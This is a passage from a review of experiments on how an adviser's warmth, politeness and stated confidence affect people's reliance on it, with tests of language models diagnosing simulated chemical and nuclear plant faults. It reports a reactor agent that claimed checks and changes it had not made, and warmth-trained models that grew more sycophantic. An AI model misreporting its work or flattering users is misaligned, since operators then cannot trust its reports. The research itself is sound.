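A general rise in agreement also explains why overall accuracy did not change significantly. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so the extra right answers people accepted roughly cancelled out the extra wrong ones. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, the same rise in agreement would improve overall accuracy, even though people would accept more of the adviser's errors.

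When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, the fall in participants' accuracy was less clear than the rise in their agreement with it, probably because the questions had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. Operators face a similar difficulty, since they can reject a diagnosis of a faulty transmitter and still not know what is happening in the tower.

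The browsing records give no evidence that people accepted more from the warm chatbot because they checked less. Warmth had no significant effect on whether participants visited ordinary websites, consulted other AI tools or sent the chatbot further messages. Checking depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and sixty-three did so for none. Visits are an incomplete measure of checking, as Manzey and colleagues found, so warmth may still have affected how carefully people read.

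Differences between participants mattered more than the chatbot's manner. Participants who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were much less likely to accept a wrong answer, and those who generally trusted chatbots were more likely to. Participants rated both the difficulty and their trust after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its warmth could have influenced the ratings. If it did, adjusting for them, as the analysis did, would distort the estimate of warmth's total effect.

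The two chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth. Participants rated the warm one 5.7 and the neutral one 4.8, which was already above the middle of the scale. A terse control-room message and a chatty one might differ more in warmth than these chatbots did.

### Personality and human likeness

Some designers give an adviser a whole personality rather than just a friendly phrase. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues that found people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. The finding does not show how often people followed the worse guidance, and extroversion is a broader trait than warmth.

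The other findings they cite are mixed. Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that people saw a warmer chatbot as less risky, but warmth did not make them more willing to accept chatbots as a technology. Cao and colleagues (2024) found that people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more humanlike. If the same held in a plant, human likeness could weaken the lesson that Manzey and colleagues' students learned from seeing their aid fail once, because an operator who excuses an early failure may not become more careful.

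Letting users adjust an adviser's personality may also increase their trust. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders while discussing stress, a nightmare and a team project. Participants reported greater trust. None of the tasks included deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether that trust would have led them into errors.

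In some settings, mistakes affect trust much more than manners do. *Understandable Robots* (2022) reports that trust averaged 4.70 when a robot behaved correctly and 1.92 when it made a mistake, a gap of 2.78 points. The gap between polite and non-polite behaviour was 0.28 points, which was not significant. People in such an experiment can see the robot fail, but an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not discover the mistake for hours, and the adviser's manner has more opportunity to influence trust in the meantime.

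Trust ratings may not reliably show how much people rely on an adviser. In Pak and colleagues' experiment, students who used the polite chatbot accepted fewer of its errors than students who used the neutral one, although they trusted it no less. In Guyton's experiment, reported reliance on the ranked list changed, but overall trust did not.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments used very different versions of friendliness:

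| Experiment | Participants | Friendlier version | Compared with | Result with the friendlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Miller | 16 pilots and non-pilots | Considerate timing | Repeated interruptions | Better diagnosis, more trust |
| Dorneich and colleagues | 8 volunteers | Minor messages held back | All messages by radio | Better main tasks, less awareness |
| de Visser and colleagues | 14 people | Friendly voice | Rude voice | Lower accuracy |
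| Guyton | 204 students | Praise and apologies | Curt feedback and reproaches | Less reliance on the ranked list |
| Pak and colleagues | 120 students with a chatbot | Politeness markers | Neutral answers | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Yazan and colleagues | 199 adults | Enthusiasm and emojis | Neutral answers | More agreement, right or wrong |

The findings conflict less once reliance is separated from performance. Guyton's students did better with the rude system, while Pak and colleagues' students accepted fewer errors from the polite one. Both groups may have relied less on the more polite system. Relying less on an aid lowers the score when the aid is usually right and raises it when the aid is wrong. Pak and colleagues interpret Guyton's earlier experiment in much this way, and they tested students with wrong answers from the system because extra reliance would do harm there.

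The conflicting results for the polite and warm chatbots are harder to explain away, because both experiments counted how often people accepted wrong answers. Formal politeness and warmth may have opposite effects. "With respect" softens a claim and keeps a distance from the reader, which might make people stop and consider the answer. "Amazing question!" compliments the reader and suggests a friendly relationship, which might make people more inclined to go along with the answer. This would fit both results, but neither experiment included both styles, so this is a guess.

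The polite wrong answers may have contained hints, which would be a simpler explanation. Yazan and colleagues took more care to keep the content fixed, giving all the warm answers the same opening and closing structure and checking that right and wrong answers looked alike. Their experiment is therefore the better guide to the effect of manner alone, although its result is less statistically certain.

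Feedback may also have mattered. Pak and colleagues told students after every question whether they had answered correctly, so a student with either chatbot could learn within a few minutes that it was often wrong. The procedure that Yazan and colleagues describe includes no such feedback, so first impressions may have had more influence. Plants are probably closer to the second case, because although an operator sometimes learns the cause of an alarm quickly, they may have to wait until maintenance staff open up a transmitter, or may never find out.

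Rudeness can distract or discourage people, so a polite system's advantage over a rude one does not show that it would beat a neutral one. Few companies would sell a rude control-room adviser, so their practical choice is between plain and friendly messages. Of these experiments, only the two with chatbots compared plain messages with friendly ones.

The advisers' error rates also differed. Guyton's adviser was wrong 20% or 40% of the time, Pak and colleagues' 30% and Yazan and colleagues' 50%. People who meet an error every second or third question have good reason to be wary. An adviser that a plant considered fit for use would presumably be wrong much less often, and its users would be more willing to accept its advice from the start. If a warm manner also doubled the odds of following the wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the share of aided students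 who did so would rise from 43% to about 61%. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the effect carries over in this way.

Finally, people had little to lose in any of these tasks. A student who accepted a false claim about an architect lost a quiz point, and one who sent the wrong taxi saw a message in red. Higher stakes might make people check advice more and be less influenced by the adviser's manner. But they might equally come with a heavy workload, which leaves less time to check and could make manner more influential. The stakes in the battlefield game were too low to show which is more likely.

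The evidence therefore does not support broad claims that polite automation increases or reduces reliance. Pak and colleagues cite a systematic review by Ribino (2023), *The role of politeness in human–machine interactions*, for the view that it increases reliance, but their own experiment and Guyton's suggest the opposite. For the messages about the filling tower, the best evidence is for avoiding interruptions, provided that the operator still sees what the adviser held back. Moderate evidence suggests that operators would accept a warm message more often than a plain one, whether or not it was right. The evidence that a "please" would protect the operator from overreliance is weak, because it depends on polite answers that may also have sounded less sure.

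### No plant operators among the participants

None of these experiments used refinery, chemical or nuclear operators. The most similar participants were the pilots in Parasuraman and Miller's small group, who had experience supervising a machine through instruments. The others were students, volunteers and members of the public, doing tasks that were new to most of them.

Operators might resist the influence of a friendly manner better than the students did. They know their plant, they can compare an adviser's diagnosis with flow and pressure readings, and they are trained to confirm important information. The students had no comparable way to check who designed a castle. Experienced operators may also have more confidence in their own judgement, which, based on Lee and Moray's findings, would reduce their reliance on the adviser.

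But there are reasons to expect operators to be vulnerable too. They use the same system for months, see it give mostly good advice and may have to respond to it when they are tired or in the middle of an alarm flood. The longest of these experiments had 200 short trials, and none followed people over weeks of work. A warm manner might lose its effect once it becomes familiar, or it might help build a working relationship in which operators feel no need to question the adviser. Only experiments with operators who have used an adviser for some time could show which happens.

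## Experiments on stated confidence and claims of expertise

Stated confidence, unlike a warm greeting, can help an operator decide which messages to check. If an adviser says it is "95% sure" that a transmitter is faulty and "55% sure" that a valve is leaking, and its past confidence figures have matched how often it was right, an operator with time to check only one should check the valve.

Confident wording may also be unrelated to accuracy. A language model can write "certainly" whether its evidence is strong or weak. An expert label stays the same from one message to the next, so even a true label can't help an operator tell the adviser's good diagnoses from its bad ones.

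### An adviser that is 90% sure and 70% right

Suppose an adviser says it is "90% sure" of each of 50 sensor-fault diagnoses, and 35 of them are right. Its accuracy is 70%, so its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high. An operator who believes the stated figure would expect 5 of the diagnoses to be wrong, when 15 are.

Whether this operator checks the diagnoses depends on the burden of checking. Assume that an unchecked error causes a loss of 100 units, as in the earlier example, and that a check always reveals the error. Accepting a diagnosis with a 10% chance of being wrong then leads to an average loss of 10 units. On a quiet shift, when the burden of a check is 5 units, the operator checks all 50 diagnoses and the overstatement does no harm. On a busier shift, when the burden of a check is 20 units, the operator accepts all 50 without checking, expecting to lose 500 units,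 and loses 1,500. The burden of checking them all would have been 1,000 units. The overstated figure leads to a worse decision only when the burden of a check is between 10 and 30 units.

Correcting the figure to 70% would help, but the operator would then have to check everything. Confidence that rises and falls with accuracy is more useful, as this comparison for the busier shift shows. The adviser makes 15 errors in every row.

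| Stated confidence | What a trusting operator does | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| "90%" on all 50 | Checks none | 15 × 100 = 1,500 |
| "70%" on all 50 | Checks all 50 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 |
| "90%" on 30 (27 right), "40%" on 20 (8 right) | Checks the 20 doubtful ones | 20 × 20 + 3 × 100 = 700 |

A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, define it as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions at each level of confidence. If the overconfident adviser also gave 50 diagnoses at "60% sure" and got 30 of them right, its calibration error would be:

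(50/100) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The average understates the gap by half and doesn't show that it occurs only in the confident messages, which operators are least likely to check.

An operator would need a fairly long record to notice that an adviser is overconfident. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would still make three or more errors in its first ten diagnoses about 7% of the time, so three early errors are weak evidence of overconfidence. The probability that it would make 15 or more errors in 50 diagnoses is below one in 10,000. But the operator can only count the errors that someone discovers.

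### Confidence figures for network faults and icing

In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, Salvador and Sundstrom (1994) trained people to diagnose faults in a communications network, a task quite close to a control-room operator's. An automated agent then proposed a diagnosis and gave the probability that it was right. Participants could look at several kinds of information about the network before accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. When the stated probability was higher, they accepted more diagnoses, including wrong ones, and examined fewer pieces of information.

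The operator in the worked example is less likely to check a diagnosis when the stated confidence is high, which is sensible if those diagnoses are more accurate. Some will still be wrong, and the operator will miss more of these errors because of the reduced checking. An accurate confidence display therefore concentrates the remaining overreliance in the messages with the highest stated confidence. A plant that used one would need to know how dangerous those errors could be.

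The best evidence that accurate confidence information helps professionals comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw the aid's confidence, which was continually updated. The pilots who saw these updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

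That last result matters for a control room, where an operator may act on a wrong diagnosis and see no effect for several minutes. An operator who knew that the adviser had been unsure, or had since become less sure, would have a reason to reconsider. But an icing aircraft responds faster than a distillation tower, so the pilots found out sooner than a plant operator would that their first response had failed.

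Such information was worth adding because wrong advice had left pilots worse off than having no aid in Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, their paper on the experiment, reports that the 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches, and that wrong advice did particular harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Pilots who didn't recognise the condition presumably had little evidence of their own to check the advice against.

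### What the word "expert" does

An expert system is an older kind of AI program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, and its name implies expertise. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga showed 84 people advice that came with the same arguments but was credited to either an expert system or a human. The participants judged the expert systems more objective and rational than the human advisers.

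In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) studied 71 people who received wrong advice. Of these, 36 agreed with it every time. Compared with the other 35, they reported less mental effort, remembered less of the material and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead. He explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people who make little effort rely on surface cues, such as a speaker's status, instead of weighing the arguments.

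Participants' own answers determined which of the two groups they were in, so the comparison can't show that the expert label caused the low effort. Some participants may have been less interested in the task. Still, the result suggests that an operator who finds a case easy may have overlooked what was difficult about it.

Spain and Bliss varied both the label and the confidence figure in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009). Forty-one students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. A detection aid then stated a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% that a target was present. These figures were accurate, since a target was present in the stated percentage of trials at each level. About half of the students used an "expert" aid, which the experimenters described as highly advanced with superior test scores, and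 the others used a "novice" aid, described as obsolete with inferior scores. Both aids performed identically. After each decision, the students learned whether they had been right.

A false alarm here means reporting a target that was not there. With poor images, the rates were:

| Stated confidence | "Novice" aid | "Expert" aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.68 | Significant (p = 0.01) |
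| 75% | 0.74 | 0.87 | Not significant (p = 0.09) |

The label made no significant difference at 25% confidence, or at any confidence level when the images were clear. It therefore mattered only when the students' own evidence was weak. The statistical support for this pattern is moderate. The label's effect depended significantly on confidence and image quality for how often students reported a target, but the same test fell just short of significance for false alarms (p = 0.07).

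One of the printed figures may also be wrong. The average false-alarm rate across both groups at 50% confidence is given as 0.58, which cannot be right if one group scored 0.58 and the other 0.68. A difference of 0.10 also would not be significant in groups this small. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 0.18, so the label may have had a larger effect at 50% confidence than the table shows.

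The confidence figure had a much bigger effect than the label. With poor images, the rate of false alarms (reports of a target that was absent) rose from 0.41 at 25% confidence to 0.81 at 75%, compared with 0.57 when students had no aid. Even with clear images, it rose from 0.26 to 0.63.

Calculations from the paper's totals show that, with poor images and 75% confidence, students using the "expert" aid reported a target in about 84% of the trials that had one and 87% of those that did not. With the "novice" aid, both rates were about 74%. Neither group could tell the two kinds of trial apart, so sensitivity was roughly zero and the label only made students more willing to report a target. At 75% confidence this was reasonable, because someone who cannot see the target does best by always reporting one. That reasoning does not justify the extra false alarms at 50% confidence.

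An operator who is filling the tower with the help of two working flow meters and a readable gauge resembles a student shown a clear image. The Texas City operator, who had a faulty outlet meter and an unreadable sight glass, was closer to a student shown a poor one. An expert label would probably have the most influence in a control room like his, where the operator has few reliable readings to check the advice against. However, trained operators differ greatly from students guessing at images shown for one second, and an operator can usually look for more evidence.

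### "I'm not sure" and "I am certain"

Language models usually express confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Share relying on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
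| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Wording alone moved reliance across almost the whole range. "Pretty confident" led to far more reliance than "pretty sure", though the phrases mean much the same. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so gaps of ten or fifteen points may be due to chance. The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is much too large to be explained by chance.

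Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested uncertain wording in AI answers on people who could check them by following links or using any other source. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. One group saw no expressions of uncertainty. In another, half of the answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third saw impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

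First-person expressions of uncertainty made people agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the gain appeared to come from less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The experimenters chose at random which answers would sound uncertain, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Since accuracy rose, hedging must have reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. An equal reduction would have left accuracy unchanged, because half the answers were wrong and there were only two options. Hedging probably prompted some people to look for other evidence.

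Hedging could do harm when an adviser is usually right. Suppose that it lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and of right advice by 5. Over 1,000 messages from an adviser that is right 95% of the time, operators would accept 10 fewer errors but reject about 48 more correct messages. That might still be worthwhile for a tower that could overflow. But if every message were hedged, operators would soon learn to skip the hedge.

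An adviser can also sound more confident by writing longer explanations. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In UC Irvine's account of the research (2025), the researchers warn that people tend to overestimate what language models can do. A plant that asks its adviser for fuller explanations could therefore make it more persuasive without meaning to.

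### Do people notice overconfidence?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment similar to the worked example. Participants guessed which of three places a city photo showed, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. All three versions of the AI were right 70% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60%, 70% and 80%. Each version had 42 users.

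| | States 60% | States 70% | States 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Overstating the AI's confidence by only ten points removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. People adopted its wrong advice 28% of the time with the accurate figures and 41% of the time with the inflated ones. Understating confidence was about as harmful, because it made people reject good advice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions.

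A second experiment gave another 126 people more help. The experimenters told them whether the AI's stated confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and during practice gave them feedback on each answer and on the AI's overall performance. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and they adopted less of its wrong advice. But they also came to distrust its predictions, which were no less accurate than before, and rejected more of its right answers. Their final results did not improve significantly, and an operator warned that an adviser exaggerates would likewise still have to work out which messages to doubt.

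People can do better when they have a clear signal and plenty of practice. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly said which colour of dots was more numerous. The two colours were equally numerous, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned the right answer immediately after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% in the last ten trials, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers.

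Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with two quantities, a person's baseline trust b and sensitivity to confidence w:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI states and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people treated "90%" as about 89%. After each trial, b and w shift in proportion to the person's error. With the learning rates estimated for the overconfident AI, one wrong answer given at "90%" would lower a typical person's reading of the next "90%" to about 82%.

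Operators seldom get such immediate feedback, and the experiment's AI was also unusually easy to learn from. Its confidence figures were too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge could have been correct 97% of the time. When the experimenters made higher confidence mean lower accuracy, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions.

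Confidence scores do not seem especially good at restoring trust after an adviser makes a mistake, either. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was wrong. Trust dropped immediately and then slowly recovered, but it recovered no better with confidence scores than with an explanation of the system's abilities or a chance to give feedback.

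### Does better calibration change decisions?

Nizri and colleagues tested whether correcting stated probabilities improves people's decisions, as it should if people take confidence at face value. The study involved 150 people using rain forecasts and 175 people deciding on loans. Correcting the forecasting program's probabilities cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions followed the corrected figures hardly any more closely than the original ones. Trust ratings did not change significantly. However, the original error averaged only about nine points, so most of the figures can't have changed much. The test therefore provides little evidence about an adviser whose confident messages are 20 points too high.

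Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the corrected figures for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. With the values used in the study, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. The researchers therefore displayed inflated figures, and people's decisions followed the predictions more closely than with accurate figures.

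This method would be questionable in a plant. Under the formula, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would display a confidence of about 85%. An operator who weighed that number against the burden of checking would check too rarely, as in the worked example. Increasing agreement with a program's predictions is also a different goal from catching its errors.

Still, overstated confidence can sometimes help. Nizri and colleagues cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI that appeared more confident than it was. The city-photo experiment had the opposite result. Exaggeration might help people who would otherwise reject too much good advice, as some people do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants scored 37% alone and 50% after seeing the answers of an AI that was right about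 76% of the time. They had been told its accuracy and would have scored about 76% by copying it. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the shortfall is large. A plant could not safely use exaggeration to correct this, because the same inflated figure would reach operators who already accept too much advice.

Other recent experiments found that confidence information had modest effects. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people felt surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explaining the AI's uncertainty did not significantly change how much they said they relied on it.

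Where a display shows uncertainty may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words the model had been less likely to choose.

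Shading the words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The diagram did not increase agreement, but it reduced checking. People with the diagram clicked on source links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw no uncertainty. None of the displays significantly changed the accuracy of people's answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without other sources. But the same model produced both the answer and the scores, and such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong. An operator who studied a similar diagram instead of opening the flow display would feel they had checked the diagnosis, but would have seen no independent evidence.

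### Colour-coded confidence for nuclear staff

Idaho National Laboratory has begun to study confidence displays for the nuclear industry. Yamani and colleagues describe a chat interface for a program that diagnoses equipment faults, in which coloured shading shows how much confidence to place in parts of the answer. In June 2025 they reported no results, but they were running experiments on how the colours affect behaviour, trust and eye movements, and were extending the work to compare university students with laboratory employees.

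A conference paper from the laboratory four months later, *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), proposes using signal detection theory to compare people's trust in a model with the model's trustworthiness, but reports no experiment. The laboratory's employees probably know more about nuclear plants than most students, but they are not necessarily licensed operators, so even good results from them would need repeating with control-room crews.

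## Tests of language models on plant faults and on the cost of warmth

The harm an adviser's manner can do depends partly on how often the adviser is wrong, since an operator can only accept errors that the adviser makes. Some studies have measured how language models handle simulated plant faults without human users. Others have tested whether training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate. None did both, so the effect of warmth on plant diagnosis has to be inferred from the two kinds of study.

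### Keeping a simulated plant within its limits

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested three reasoning models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant, based on a real process, that control engineers often use as a test case. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

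Software gave the model a summary of the plant at regular intervals and whenever an alarm sounded. The summary listed alarms, trends, the time left before each limit was reached and any mismatch in the material balance, a calculation the Texas City crew did not have. The model then chose one of twelve listed diagnoses and one action, such as changing a set point, cutting production or doing nothing, but it could not move a valve directly.

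The test covered 13 situations, each run three times with different measurement noise. With the ordinary controls alone, the plant reached a safety trip in 15 of the 39 runs.

| Configuration | Runs kept within limits | Right diagnosis at least once | Proposals rejected by fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controls only | 24 of 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 85% | 3 |
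| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 82% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 77% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74% | 13 |

Keeping the plant running was easier than identifying what was wrong with it. A simple table of rules kept it running as well as the best model did, because the plant's protective functions only needed switching on. But the rules identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, while Sonnet-5 at high effort identified it in all 15.

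The diagnosis matters more for an adviser, since the operator has to decide whether to believe it. The diagnosis scores are generous because Alhazmi counted a run as correct if any of up to twelve diagnoses was right. Accuracy was lower when only the last one counted. An operator who acted on the first message would probably have seen more errors than the table indicates.

Three of the 156 runs with a model ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a feed imbalance as a sticking valve. At high effort, it identified the imbalance in the same situation and kept the plant running. GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips, once by intervening in a disturbance that would have corrected itself and once by replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

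The models also acted in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, though only one of these interventions led to a trip. But in a control room, each would have been an unnecessary recommendation, and the experiments on false alarms suggest that operators would start to ignore an adviser that made so many.

A program checked each change the model proposed before it reached the plant. It compared the change with fixed limits, then simulated the next six hours and rejected changes that it predicted would trip the plant. With these checks removed, Sonnet-5 at high effort still kept the plant within limits in all 39 runs. Alhazmi did not repeat this test with GLM-5.2, which had far more proposals rejected. All three trips followed actions that had passed the checks, partly because the program judged each action separately and its simulation left out the actual disturbance.

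Alhazmi did not simulate sensor faults, so the results can't show whether these models would distinguish a filling tower from a failed transmitter. The study also did not compare the models with human operators.

### Faults that look alike

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) did include a faulty sensor. Its simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions. Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, such as a stopped pump, a leak, a loss of cooling or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without intervention, the plant stops in 18 of the scenarios.

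A rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three ranked a true fault in their top three every time. Many of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, including a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor. The operator at the filling tower has the same trouble telling a real process fault from a bad reading. GPT-5 mini's two errors give an error rate of 10%, but with only 20 scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

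Some of the proposed actions made matters worse. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the column was leaking, and GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes instead of 46. Extra information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In several follow-up trials, both GPT-5 models proposed drawing more liquid from a draining drum even though their input included its level.

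Vyas and Mercangöz compared several checks on the models' proposals. A second call to the same model could review them, or a simulation could project their effects over 30 minutes. Alternatively, fixed rules could require the model to cite real readings, name the hazard and follow the plant's procedures. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped:

| Check | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
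|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Having a model review its own proposals helped little and sometimes made things worse, perhaps because the reviewing call was prone to the same errors as the first. The fixed rules helped Llama, the smallest model, most, but they also required it to fill in a structured record, which may have guided it towards a sensible action. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

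The simulation check used a perfect copy of the plant, which no real plant could have. The plant's clock also stopped while the models worked, and average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes. But the models were small and much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so a leading model would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Agents for a reactor simulator

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute have built a series of language-model agents for a simulator of a small nuclear reactor. In *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) had one agent deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so affects the reactor's power. The agent also had to write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. The abstract reports that the agent could execute commands and adapt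 operating parameters, but gives no failure rate.

Lee, Kim and Yu (2025), in *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, found a more worrying fault in a related system, which occasionally reported checks and changes it had not made. It made them when told to again. If an adviser falsely reported that it had compared the feed and outlet flows, the operator would have less reason to compare them.

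In that system, a separate program trained on simulator data diagnosed the faults with at least 98% accuracy. NEI Magazine's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* describes a similar arrangement, in which a language model explains the results of a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID and queries the tool for more detail. The language model could still garble the explanation, but it would have less opportunity to misdiagnose the fault.

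*Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) describes a test of an agent that proposed a plan and waited for the operator's approval. The agent succeeded in all 20 runs and never acted before approval. In each run, a single reading crossed a preset limit, and the operator had no bad plan to reject, so the test provides little evidence about whether approval works as a safeguard.

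A longer task was much harder. In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to restart a reactor after a trip by following a 26-step procedure. The completion rate over 100 runs was 66.12% for a single agent and 78.46% when a separate agent had to approve each plan. A share of 100 runs would be a whole percentage, so these figures may be the average share of the procedure completed.

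Most failures came in the second half, where the steps depend heavily on one another. The single agent lost track of instructions it had looked up earlier. The approving agent caught some errors but sometimes kept rejecting plans until the run stalled. Review by a second agent helped more here than in OperAItor, possibly because comparing a plan with a written procedure is easier than predicting how a plant will respond.

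### Training models to be warm

None of these tests varied the models' tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the tone and measured the errors, though on general and medical questions rather than plant faults. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before this training, the models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task.

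The trained models made more errors on all four kinds of question. They did even worse when the user expressed sadness or stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user wrote | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a remark about the stakes | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
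| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above most of these averages. The larger figures presumably describe particular models and conditions. Even the average increase of 7.4 points is substantial, because it amounts to about 60% more errors relative to each task's original error rate.

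Warmth training made the models about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, a mistake the original models also made.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This is the best evidence that warmth itself caused the extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

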